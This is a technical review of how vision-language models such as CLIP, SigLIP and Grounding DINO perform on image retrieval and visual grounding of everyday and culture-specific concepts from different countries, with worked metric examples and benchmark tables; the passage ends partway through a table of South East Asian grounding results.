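# Geo-diverse image retrieval and visual grounding of culture-specific concepts in vision-language models

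## What is being measured, and how the gap was first found

Vision-language models are neural networks that learn from images and text together so that they can relate the two. Most of their training data comes from the web, and they work less well on pictures from much of Africa, Asia and South America than on pictures from North America and Europe. For example, in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024) showed several models a photograph containing a bayong, a type of bag from the Philippines, and had each model draw a box around it. The models frequently boxed a person instead. With the ogene, a double-bell instrument from Nigeria, some of them boxed somebody's arm, perhaps because an arm has a similar shape.

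### The two tasks

Finding the bayong is a case of visual grounding, which means marking the region of an image that a word or phrase refers to. The usual score, intersection over union (IoU), compares the model's box with one that a person has drawn. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Bhatia and colleagues follow the common rule that a box is correct if its IoU is above 0.5. This is stricter than it sounds, because a box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The two boxes then share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5.

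The other task is image retrieval, in which the model ranks a collection of images by how well each one matches a text query. In Bhatia and colleagues' benchmark, the queries are universal concepts, such as breakfast, a funeral or a wedding, which are found in nearly every culture but look different from one to another. Their grounding task instead uses culture-specific concepts, which are objects, dishes, garments or practices that belong to particular cultures, like the molinillo, a Mexican whisk. The distinction is not always clear, since the mehendi ceremony is culture-specific but is part of an Indian wedding, and weddings are universal. Either task can use either type of concept, and other benchmarks mix them differently.

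The distinction matters because the errors differ. A model trained mainly on Western weddings still connects the word "wedding" to real weddings, but only to a narrow range of them, so its results are lopsided. The same model may have no usable connection for the word "bayong".

### Two encoders and a grid of similarities

Much of the field builds on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encoder takes images and the other takes text. Their vectors have the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly.

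Training runs in batches, which for CLIP contain 32,768 image-caption pairs each. The image encoder computes a vector for every picture in the batch, and the text encoder computes one for every caption. CLIP scales all the vectors to length 1, so the dot product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It computes this similarity for every picture with every caption, which gives an N × N grid for a batch of N pairs. The N numbers on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the rest.

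The quantity to minimise, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, set it out, is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of picture $i$, $y_i$ the vector of its caption, and $t$ a scale that the model learns along the way. The first fraction is a softmax. It gives the probability of the right caption for picture $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second fraction does the same in the other direction, for the right picture given the caption.

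In an invented example, $t$ is 10 and a photo of a bayong has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of two others, about a dog and a bridge. The right caption then gets a probability of 0.79, and the first term contributes a loss of 0.24. If a caption about another kind of bag, also at 0.3, replaces the dog caption, the probability falls to 0.47 and the loss roughly triples. Captions that nearly fit therefore give the model the strongest training signal for distinguishing a bayong from similar objects. A random batch from the web contains many captions about things like dogs and bridges, but probably very few about other Philippine bags.

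The method also assumes that no caption in the batch fits any other image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two wedding photos, the method treats each photo as a mismatch for the other's caption, even if both captions fit both photos.

Zhai and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid loss and named the resulting model SigLIP. The softmax compares all the captions in a batch with one another for each picture. The sigmoid loss instead classifies each picture-caption pair separately as matching or not and sums the errors, so the term for one pair does not depend on the others. In a batch of CLIP's size, mismatched pairs outnumber matched ones by more than 32,000 to one. To keep that imbalance from dominating early training, SigLIP has a bias term, initially −10, that makes "no match" the default prediction. The gains are mostly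 practical. The sigmoid loss needs less memory and does clearly better than the softmax in batches below about 16,000, but the difference shrinks as batches grow, and SigLIP performed best at about 32,000. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept the sigmoid loss and added further training objectives.

Neither loss contains anything about place. What a model associates with "wedding" depends on the wedding photos in its data, and the people who assemble the data decide much of what it includes. To collect CLIP's pairs, Radford and colleagues looked for captions containing one of 500,000 search terms. The list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

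### What the vectors are good for

Retrieval needs no further training. The image encoder processes the whole collection once, the text encoder turns the query into a vector, and the system sorts the images by cosine similarity. The standard score is recall at k, the share of queries for which the right item is among the top k results. On COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday photographs, the large version of SigLIP 2 at its lowest resolution has a recall at 1 of 54.7%, meaning it ranks the right photo first for slightly more than half the captions. Tschannen and colleagues report that it reaches 46.5% on a set with captions in 36languages, against 30.9% for the original SigLIP. Recall at k works well when a caption fits one photo, but not for a query like "wedding", which has many right answers, because five church weddings with white dresses would get a perfect score.

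Zero-shot classification reverses the comparison by matching one image against a list of possible labels. The text encoder converts each label into a vector, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a stove", and the model picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of the pictures on ImageNet, the best-known test of image classification, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. The wording of labels matters because some words are ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and that ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. Most of the regional comparisons below use classification because it is easy to score, so they provide only indirect evidence about retrieval, through the vectors both tasks share.

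Grounding requires additional components, because a model that reduces an image to a single vector cannot draw a box. Some grounding systems are dedicated detectors that match phrases to regions. Others are multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input and write the box's coordinates as text. These models often reuse the image encoder from a contrastive model. KOSMOS-2 and LLaVA-1.5, two of the models that Bhatia and colleagues tested, each use a CLIP image encoder, so they may well lack whatever CLIP failed to learn about a bayong.

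Contrastive training alone also leaves an encoder rather weak at locating things. Tschannen and colleagues attached a new box-predicting module to frozen encoders and measured accuracy on RefCOCO, a common grounding test. The large SigLIP scored 67% and the large SigLIP 2 scored 86%, an improvement they attribute to including captioning and box prediction in SigLIP 2's pretraining.

### The audits of 2017 and 2019

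Researchers noticed the regional gap before any of these models existed. In 2017, image classifiers were usually trained on a public collection with a fixed list of labels, most often ImageNet or Google's Open Images. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined where the pictures in these two collections came from. Using web-address metadata and surrounding text, they could assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%. In ImageNet, where they could place a smaller portion, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The pictures they could place may not be typical of the rest, but the estimates would have to be far off for China's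 and India's shares to come close to their shares of the world's population.

Shankar and colleagues then checked whether the imbalance affected classifiers trained on the collections. Raters in Hyderabad searched the web for pictures of given labels from a community they identified with, though they struggled to find any for some labels, such as "infielder". The ImageNet classifier tended to label the bridegrooms in these pictures "chain mail" (a type of armour). Other wrong answers included "academic gown" and "vestment". When Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the pictures most influenced the answer, the map highlighted the face in every case they looked at, even though one would expect the clothes to have caused the errors.

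For a wider comparison, they gathered web photos from 15 countries. The Open Images classifier gave American bridegrooms consistently high scores, while scores for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread across the whole range. This evidence covers only a few labels, mostly for people, and they acknowledge a flaw in it, which is that a classifier had helped to select the web photos. Photos too unfamiliar for that classifier to recognize would have been left out, so the comparison probably understates the gap.

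In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used a better dataset, Dollar Street, for which photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. After dropping abstract categories such as "most loved item", they had 20,455 pictures in 117 classes. In February 2019 they ran these through the commercial recognition services of Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and they also tested a sixth model trained only on public data. People then judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the true label.

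All six systems showed the same pattern. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for pictures from the United States than for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Every service whose answers the paper prints identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home living on $288 a month as food, with suggestions including cheese, bread and cake.

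Poor homes are also concentrated in certain countries, so DeVries and colleagues repeated the income analysis on the 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so geography cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the gap may also come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its purpose, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household can be a clay pot or a pan that keeps things cool. A system that answered "pot" would be marked wrong even though it described the picture correctly.

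They suggested that the gap came from where the training pictures were taken and from the habit of collecting them with English search words. When they searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. They added that some things have no English word to search for.

CLIP did away with the fixed list of labels, but it did not narrow the gap between Europe and Africa in *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which compared it with a classifier trained on ImageNet, using newly commissioned photographs of everyday objects. CLIP was far more accurate overall, scoring 85.8% on pictures from Europe and 78.7% on pictures from Africa, while the ImageNet classifier scored 69.9% and 62.7%. The gap was about seven points for both. It could be much larger for single objects, and CLIP recognised more than 88% of European fences but about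 60% of African ones.

### Six test sets

Later studies reuse the same few collections. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) presented an enlarged Dollar Street with 38,479 pictures of household items, each labelled with its country and household income. MLCommons' *Dollar Street* page lists 63 countries and 289 topics, but model tests often use only the 96 topics that correspond to ImageNet classes.

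For the GeoDE dataset, Ramaswamy and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves and storefronts, and obtained 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each. The pictures are divided roughly equally among regions and among objects, unlike those in collections scraped from the web.

Google Landmarks v2 contains over five million images of more than 200,000 landmarks, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, according to *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a small, geographically varied subset of 1,542 images, showing 884 landmarks in 84 countries. The models had to choose each landmark's English name from the full list.

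Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues built MaRVL (*Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, 2021) by hiring native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish to name common concepts in their own culture and find pictures of them. About a fifth of the concepts were missing from WordNet, the English word database behind ImageNet. Each of MaRVL's 5,670 items pairs a statement with two pictures, and the model must decide whether the statement is true. Other researchers also use the concepts by themselves as a classification test.

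*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, a set of 886 multiple-choice questions about what is happening in 328 stills, mainly from films and television series of East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the West. VisualBERT, an early vision-language model, answered 64.4% of the questions correctly on the Western stills and 45.5% on the East Asian ones. The gap was much smaller for British and American people who took a sample of the same test.

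For *Crossmodal-3600*, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) selected 100 photographs for each of 36 languages and collected 261,375 captions, which native or fluent speakers wrote from scratch rather than translating from English. The photographs were supposed to come from places where the language is spoken, but the selection procedure had already assigned the suitable Indian ones to Bengali and Telugu, so the 100 for Hindi were chosen from anywhere in the world.

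## Retrieving images of everyday scenes from many countries

Recall at k does not measure variety, and standard retrieval tests such as COCO consist mostly of pictures from North America and Europe. Bhatia and colleagues therefore designed the retrieval half of their benchmark, GlobalRG, to measure variety as well. A model receives a query that names no country, such as "breakfast", and ranks 3,000 pictures from 50 countries. One score measures how many of the top results are correct, and another measures how varied their countries are.

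### The collection

Bhatia and colleagues chose 20 queries that a photograph can show from a list of 369 "human universals" compiled from the work of Donald Brown and Steven Pinker. Six concern food and drink (breakfast, lunch, dinner, dessert, drinks and eating habits), five are social occasions or customs (marriage, funerals, festivals, rituals and greetings), and the other nine are clothing, head coverings, dance, music, instruments, religion, farming, sports and transport.

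They found pictures by searching Google Images with sentences from CANDLE, a large corpus of sentences about cultures. They used three sentences for each concept in each country, such as one on the importance of the mehendi ceremony in Indian tradition. One researcher then checked every picture and removed any that had low resolution, contained text or combined several scenes. That left three pictures per concept per country, so every query has 150 correct answers.

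A picture's country label therefore depends on the sentence that led to it. Bhatia and colleagues describe checking image quality, so a stock photograph from an article about Kenyan breakfasts could pass and count as Kenyan. The method also favours whatever people write about a culture, which may not be what is most common there. They acknowledge that some of the pictures might reinforce stereotypes.

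### Precision and diversity

Precision at k is the share of the top k results that are correct. If four of the first five pictures for "funeral" show funerals, precision at 5 is 80%.

For the second score, diversity at k, Bhatia and colleagues use entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is divided among categories. In the form that matches their published results, it is

$$\text{diversity@}k=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i}p_i\log p_i$$

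where $p_i$ is the share of the top k pictures that come from country $i$. The score is 0 if all the pictures come from one country and 1 if each comes from a different one. They multiply it by 100 and also calculate it for ten world regions in place of countries.

The formula printed in the paper differs from the version above in two ways. Its sign is reversed, which would make every score zero or negative, and it divides by the logarithm of the number of countries among the results instead of the logarithm of k. The published scores, however, were calculated with log k. If two of five pictures share a country and the other three come from three other countries, dividing by log 5 gives 82.8 and dividing by log 4 gives 96.1. The value 82.77 appears throughout the paper's results.

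Retrieved pictures can score high on country diversity but low on regional diversity. CLIP's top five pictures for "funeral" came from China, Germany, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. Country diversity is 100 because every picture came from a different country, but regional diversity is only 31 because four of the countries are in Europe. For "dinner", the top five pictures from another model, CoCa, came from five countries in a single region, so country diversity is 100 and regional diversity is 0.

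### Results for seven models

Bhatia and colleagues tested seven models from 2021 to 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP with the same design. CoCa also learns to write captions. The other four add a component that processes images and text together.

| Model | Training pairs | Precision at 5 | Country diversity at 5 | Regional diversity at 5 |
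|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 72.5 | 94.0 | 66.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 69.5 | 95.7 | 73.4 |
| CoCa | 3 billion | 81.0 | 98.3 | 68.2 |
| TCL | 4 million | 76.0 | 92.8 | 74.0 |
| ALBEF | 14 million | 68.0 | 92.2 | 65.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 129 million | 74.0 | 98.3 | 74.3 |
| FLAVA | 70 million | 60.0 | 96.5 | 72.3 |

Precision varied much more between queries than between models. All seven models scored 100% for "transport" and at least 80% for "breakfast", but none did better than 50% for "dinner" or 60% for "lunch". This is probably because lunch and dinner can look the same in photographs, but a picture collected under "lunch" counts as wrong for "dinner". Some of the lost precision therefore probably comes from overlapping categories and has little to do with culture.

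Bhatia and colleagues attribute several of the differences to the amount of training data. They suggest that OpenCLIP gave more diverse results than CLIP because it was trained on five times as many image-text pairs, and that CoCa did well because it was trained on three billion images from a private Google collection. Their appendix casts doubt on both explanations. The model file it lists for CLIP was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion pairs, and the file it lists for OpenCLIP has the name of OpenAI's own small CLIP. If the appendix is right, the two labels are swapped and the model with less data gave the more diverse results. The file listed for CoCa was also trained on LAION-2B, not on Google's images.

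The precision figures for CLIP and OpenCLIP also have a problem. Their precision at 5 for single queries includes values of 50% and 90%, which are impossible with five pictures. Their precision at 10 is always either 0% or 100%, which looks more like precision at 1. The average precision of these two models therefore cannot safely be compared with that of the other five.

TCL surprised Bhatia and colleagues most. It had the smallest training set of the seven models, yet it came second in precision and almost first in regional diversity. They point to an extra training objective that makes the model's vectors insensitive to changes to the data, so that an altered copy of a picture gets a vector close to the original's. They suggest that a well-designed objective can sometimes make up for a smaller dataset.

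ALBEF is the most useful comparison for TCL because it has the same general design and learned from similar sources, but had more than three times as much data. TCL still scored 8 points higher in both precision and regional diversity. This fits the paper's explanation, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and 20 queries, and nobody trained the same model with and without the extra objective. TCL also ranked second from last in country diversity, and its top five pictures for "marriage" came from only two countries.

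### What chance would score

The collection has exactly three correct pictures per country for each query, so even a random selection of these would be very diverse. Bhatia and colleagues interpret country diversity scores above 90 as evidence that the models can retrieve images from a variety of places, but they give no chance level. The chance level below was calculated for this report and assumes that a system draws five pictures at random from the 150 correct ones.

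The first picture can come from any country. Of the 149 that remain, 147 are from other countries, and so on for the next three draws:

$$\frac{147}{149}\times\frac{144}{148}\times\frac{141}{147}\times\frac{138}{146}\approx 0.870$$

Random draws therefore produce five different countries 87% of the time. The remaining cases nearly all contain a single repeat.

| How the five pictures divide among countries | Diversity at 5 | Share of random draws |
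|---|---|---|
| Five different countries | 100 | 87.0% |
| Two from one country, three from others | 82.8 | 12.6% |
| Two, two and one | 65.6 | 0.27% |
| Three, one and one | 59.0 | 0.09% |
| Three and two | 41.8 | 0.001% |

Weighting each score by its share gives an average of 97.7. The two best models, CoCa and BLIP-2, scored 98.3, meaning that 18 of their 20 queries returned five different countries and two had one repeat. Random selection would return five different countries for about 17.4 of 20 queries. Ignoring the query and drawing at random from all 3,000 pictures would give an average of 96.7, higher than five of the seven models scored.

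The same calculation for regions requires the number of countries in each region. The paper lists only 49 countries, but the dataset card for *GlobalRG* also includes Somalia, which brings Africa to ten. Europe has 13 countries, North America two and the Caribbean only Jamaica. Because Europe and Africa make up almost half the collection, random draws often repeat regions and yield five different ones less than a fifth of the time. Random retrieval would score 77.7 on regional diversity, and all seven models scored lower.

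With only 20 queries, some of these differences could be luck. The average for random draws would vary between sets of 20 queries, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for countries and a little under 4 for regions. CLIP, TCL and ALBEF are clearly below chance for countries, and CLIP, CoCa and ALBEF are clearly below chance for regions. The other differences are too small to distinguish from luck. In the top ten results, all seven models are also below chance on both measures, scoring 91 to 95 for countries, where chance is 96.4, and 63 to 67 for regions, where chance is 70.1.

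So the models have only a mild tendency to group pictures from the same places, and no single country or region dominates. Bhatia and colleagues found that the regional preference depends on the query. For "farming", for example, CLIP and BLIP-2 mostly returned Western pictures of advanced machinery and large green fields, while CoCa returned pictures of people working in fields in Africa and the Middle East.

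Even a mild preference in this test could produce very lopsided results in practice, because few real collections have equal numbers of pictures from every country. Based on Shankar and colleagues' figures, a model with no geographical preference would return mostly North American and European pictures from Open Images.

### Eggs and white dresses

Bhatia and colleagues examined the top five pictures that CLIP, CoCa and BLIP-2 retrieved for each of four queries. For "breakfast", most pictures showed eggs, sausages and toast, although CLIP's five came from five countries, including South Africa, Kenya, Canada and Australia, and scored 100 for country diversity and 83 for regional diversity. The funeral pictures mostly showed black clothes. BLIP-2 tended to retrieve wedding pictures from the Middle East, but the brides still wore white.

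Diversity at k cannot detect this because it uses only each picture's label. A picture of a plate of eggs labelled "Kenya" adds as much to the score as a picture of a breakfast found only in Kenya. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss finer variation in how a culture appears.

They think the eggs and white dresses appear because the models have learned to associate breakfast with eggs and weddings with white dresses. That is plausible, but four queries are not many, and the collection could be partly responsible, since a model can only return pictures that are in it. People in Kenya do eat eggs, many brides outside the West wear white, and Google Images may have supplied Western-looking pictures for some of the sentences. Separating the two explanations would require counting how many of the 150 breakfast pictures contain eggs. Eggs in four of a model's top five pictures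 would show that the model favors them if only a third of the 150 contained eggs, but would show very little if most did.

### Later tests of retrieval across cultures

GlobalRG has been more influential as a source of pictures and concepts than as a ranking test. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues included a GlobalRG challenge in *Vision Language Models For All*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025, but the only abilities they named when announcing it were question answering and grounding. According to the dataset card, the answers to the retrieval task are not public, but each published picture is labelled with its country and concept, which are all that is needed to calculate either score.

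*CultureCLIP* (2025), which presents a version of CLIP adapted to cultural concepts, tests the reverse task, from image to text. The model matches a picture to one of several statements, such as "The picture depicts a kind of dessert in Peru", where the wrong options name other countries. This measures whether a model can recognise where a picture belongs, but not which pictures it retrieves for the query "dessert". A model might identify every country correctly and still rank pictures of European funerals first for the query "funeral".

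*CAIRe* (2025) makes a similar change to the task. It describes a method for scoring how relevant a picture is to a given culture. Its test set uses GlobalRG's 20 concepts, with some pictures from an image generator and others from DataComp-1B, a very large web collection. The queries for the web pictures name a country, as in "A realistic photo of greetings in Nigeria". A model that finds Nigerian greetings with this query may still never show them to a user who types only "greetings". Even with the country in the query, the results could be unreliable, so the researchers picked one good picture by hand from the top eight.

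Unlike GlobalRG, CAIRe includes human judgements of image content. Twenty people in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria, rated the cultural relevance of each picture from 1 to 5. Such ratings could show whether a picture is of a distinctively Kenyan breakfast or just a plate of eggs. So far, researchers have used them to check a scoring method, not to compare how models rank pictures.

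Other recent work varies the language of the query. In *PaMuk-Bench* (2026), CLIP does very badly outside English. On the measure with the highest scores, in one of the two settings tested, it falls from 0.471 for English queries to 0.001 for Hindi ones, while a version with a multilingual text encoder falls from 0.552 to 0.307. This is a serious failure for people searching in Hindi, but it concerns whether the model understands the words, not which countries its results come from. GIVL, a model with training objectives built around cultural knowledge, was tested on Wikipedia images, and other systems retrieve documents to help answer questions about a picture. Neither kind of work tests how results range across countries.

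### What current embedding models report

Models like CLIP and SigLIP are now often called embedding models. The broadest recent comparison is in *Clipstral*, by Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) at Mistral AI, which introduces a model of that name. They compare it with 13 other models from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba, including SigLIP 2, on six image retrieval benchmarks. They don't report results by country or region, or any measure like diversity at k, so the comparison doesn't show how well these models retrieve everyday scenes from different countries.

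The closest thing in it is Crossmodal-3600, where the scores are by language. These are averages of recall at 1 for finding pictures from captions and captions from pictures:

| Model | English | Average of the 35 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Clipstral | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2, largest version | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 53.4 | 49.7 |
| PE-Core, larger version | 56.3 | 13.7 |
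| TIPSv2, smaller version | 60.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 61.7 | 66.3 |

The differences are large and matter to users who do not search in English. TIPSv2 is better than Clipstral in English but almost useless in the other languages. However, Thapliyal and colleagues had every photograph captioned in all 36 languages, so a Swahili caption is as likely to describe a picture chosen for Finnish as one chosen for Swahili. A high score for Swahili therefore shows that the text encoder can process Swahili, but gives little evidence of how well the model retrieves pictures from East Africa.

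Tomasini and colleagues use two geographically varied collections, but only for classification. On Dollar Street the models score between 54% and 63%, compared with 73% to 85% on ImageNet. They report only an average for each model, not results by country or income, so it is unclear whether the gap that DeVries and colleagues found has narrowed. Dollar Street and ImageNet also differ in their labels and number of classes, which makes the lower scores on Dollar Street hard to interpret.

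The other collection, Country211, tests whether a model can name the country where a photograph was taken. The larger PE-Core gets 57% right, Clipstral 48%, and the larger TIPSv2 19%, although TIPSv2 is the best model under 4 billion parameters at finding COCO photographs from their English captions. A model can evidently be good at ordinary retrieval and still be poor at identifying countries. An image's vector may also contain enough information to identify the country without that information affecting which breakfast images rank first.

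Researchers could learn more from existing data. Each photograph in Crossmodal-3600 belongs to one language's set, so they could use a model's rankings to score each set separately and compare, for example, English captions of the Swahili and Finnish photographs. This would keep the query language fixed and vary only the pictures. It would not test broad queries such as "breakfast", which GlobalRG tests more directly, provided that its scores are reported next to the chance level.

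## Locating culture-specific objects in an image

A model can rank whole pictures with only a rough idea of what a scene looks like, but to mark a bayong within a picture, it has to connect an uncommon word to one object and separate that object from its surroundings.

### How a model produces a box

Grounding DINO, the specialist detector in most of the studies below, takes a picture and a phrase and returns boxes with scores. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and a text encoder called BERT turns the phrase into one vector for each word or piece of a word. Several layers then mix the two sets, so the picture's vectors depend on the phrase. The detector picks the 900 positions that best match the phrase, starts a candidate box at each, and adjusts the boxes in several rounds. Each box ends up with its own vector, and its score is that vector's similarity to the phrase's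 vectors. *GroundSight* (2025) notes that detectors of this type often learn the matching with a contrastive objective, so the last step resembles CLIP's comparison, applied to regions. Some box always has the highest score, even if the model hasn't learned what the phrase means.

A multimodal language model converts patches of the image into tokens, the units a language model processes, and processes them together with the request. It then outputs the coordinates of the box's left, top, right and bottom edges as text, token by token. Such a model is trained on far more text than a detector, so it may have learned from an article that a bayong is a woven bag. But it can pick the right object and still give inaccurate coordinates.

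Suppose the bayong's true box runs from 400 to 700 pixels across the image and from 350 to 650 down, while a model's box runs from 450 to 750 across and from 400 to 700 down. Each box is 300 by 300 pixels, with an area of 90,000. They overlap in a square of 250 by 250, or 62,500, so together they cover 180,000 − 62,500 = 117,500. The IoU is 62,500 / 117,500 = 0.53, just enough to count as correct.

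Another model draws a box 400 wide and 700 high around the woman carrying the bag, and the box contains the whole bag. The shared area is 90,000 and the combined area is 280,000, so the IoU is 0.32. The 0.5 rule counts this answer as wrong. Some benchmarks instead report the mean IoU over all pictures, which gives the model about a third of full credit for this picture even though it boxed the wrong object.

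### GlobalRG's grounding test

The grounding half of GlobalRG has 591 pictures from 15 countries. Bhatia and colleagues took 50 cultural keywords per country from CANDLE. They paid people from each culture to find a picture for each keyword on Google Images and draw one box around the object. They asked for pictures that also showed other things, so a picture for gochujang, a Korean sauce, might include other dishes. They kept only pictures where the box covered less than 30% of the image and YOLOv5, a standard object detector, found at least three objects.

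Most of the annotators lived in English-speaking countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain, but each had to have lived for at least 5 of the previous 15 years in the country whose pictures they annotated. A second group redrew the boxes as a check. The average IoU between the two groups' boxes ranged from 0.80 for Vietnam to 0.95 for Poland, so the groups largely agreed on where the objects were.

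The five models all date from 2023, so the results are dated. Grounding DINO had the highest average accuracy, 48%. The other four, KOSMOS-2, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, are multimodal language models. Averaged over all five models, accuracy was 64.6% for North America, 47.0% for Latin America and 44.5% for Europe. The multimodal language models scored between 31% and 35% on East Asian pictures and between 19% and 28% on South East Asian ones. Grounding DINO did well on pictures from the Philippines and scored lowest, 25%, on those from the Middle East.

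"North America" here means 26 pictures, all from Canada. The 64.6% matches 84 correct boxes in 130 attempts, with five models each trying all 26 pictures. If those attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. But an easy picture is probably easy for most of the models. If they always succeeded and failed together, the margin would be about 18 points, so the real margin is between those two figures.

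With the wider margin of error, chance could explain North America's lead over Latin America and Europe, but not its larger lead over South East Asia. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned mostly from North American images, but the region is represented by only 26 pictures, all from Canada, which are weak evidence for a claim about a continent. The Middle East is also represented by a single country, Israel, where Grounding DINO's 25% is 12 of 48 pictures.

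In South East Asia, the multimodal language models scored hardly better than a rough estimate of chance. YOLOv5 found an average of 4.4 objects in the Philippine pictures and 5.3 in the Vietnamese ones, so a model that boxed one of them at random would be right about a fifth of the time if the target were always among them. In Canada, the same guess would succeed 18% of the time, and the models scored far higher. The estimate is crude because YOLOv5 recognises only 80 everyday classes and may miss the target altogether.

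### The word, the visual form or the link

Bhatia and colleagues sort the failures into two types. In one, the model boxes an unrelated object, like the people in the bayong picture. In the other, it boxes something with a similar shape, like the arm in place of the ogene. They read both as signs that the model is unfamiliar with the concept. But the types are hard to tell apart from a box alone. The arm could also be a failure of the first type, because people are the most common objects in detectors' training data and the model may box part of a person when it doesn't recognize the word.

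A concept could be unfamiliar to a model in several ways. Its text encoder may not have learned the word "bayong", in which case the model would still find the bag if asked for a "woven bag". Its image encoder may be unable to distinguish a bayong from other bags. Or the model may have learned both the word and the visual form but not the link between them. It could then describe a bayong in text and tell one from other bags, but would box the wrong object when given the name.

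Wording matters even for common objects. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) compared different names for the same objects in pictures from LVIS, a detection dataset with many uncommon classes. Grounding DINO's average precision, a standard detection score, averaged 51.6 across equivalent names and reached 64.9 with the best ones. On COCO, the scores were 75.2 and 83.8. The objects were the same, so at least this part of the loss comes from the words. Detection should be worse still for some of GlobalRG's keywords, such as the Vietnamese "hoành thánh" for wonton, which an English text encoder is likely to split into fragments. All the multimodal language models did poorly on Vietnam.

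In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026) separated the effect of words from that of images more cleanly. They used versions of CLIP with a multilingual text encoder, kept the image encoder fixed and changed only the language of the query. They compared each patch of a picture with the vector for a word such as "pedestrian" to make a similarity map. They then took the regions with the strongest response in each map and measured their overlap (IoU) with the regions for the English word.

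The average overlap with English was 0.61 for the better-resourced languages, such as French and Russian, and 0.50 for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish. The image encoder was identical throughout, so the difference has to come from the text side. Peak similarity hardly fell, and in the smaller of the two models tested it was 98% of the English level for both groups. The word still produced a strong response, but often in a different part of the image.

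This is consistent with the model giving a high score to a box around a person when prompted for a bayong, so a threshold on that score would not catch the error. However, almost any word will match some patch of a busy street scene fairly well, so a ratio near 1 does not necessarily show that the model associates the word with the right object.

The gap between the two groups of languages widened from 0.11 to 0.14 with a larger model, which had about seven times as many parameters in its image encoder and a larger text encoder. The larger model performed better in Arabic but worse in Basque and Luxembourgish. De Curtò and colleagues think this is because the training data contain plenty of Arabic but too little of the other two languages for the model to benefit from its extra capacity.

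The study used 210 driving scenes and 11 common nouns, such as "car", "road" and "traffic light". It shows that a poorly represented word can lead a model to the wrong place even for an everyday object, but it cannot show whether models recognise what a bayong looks like. It also uses the regions found with English prompts as the reference, instead of ground-truth boxes, so in some disagreements the English region may be the wrong one.

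### South East Asia by country and category

*Rice-VL* (Pranav, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding in South East Asia, the region where GlobalRG's multimodal language models did worst. The benchmark has 990 pairs of an image and a bounding box from 11 countries, with English prompts. South East Asian annotators drew and checked the boxes. The benchmark also has a much larger set of questions about images, and one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, was tested on both parts. The score for the questions combines whether an answer is correct, fits the culture and names the right country.

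| Country | Mean IoU, average of six models | Mean IoU, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Question score, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Laos | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Malaysia | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Thailand | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Singapore | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Brunei | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
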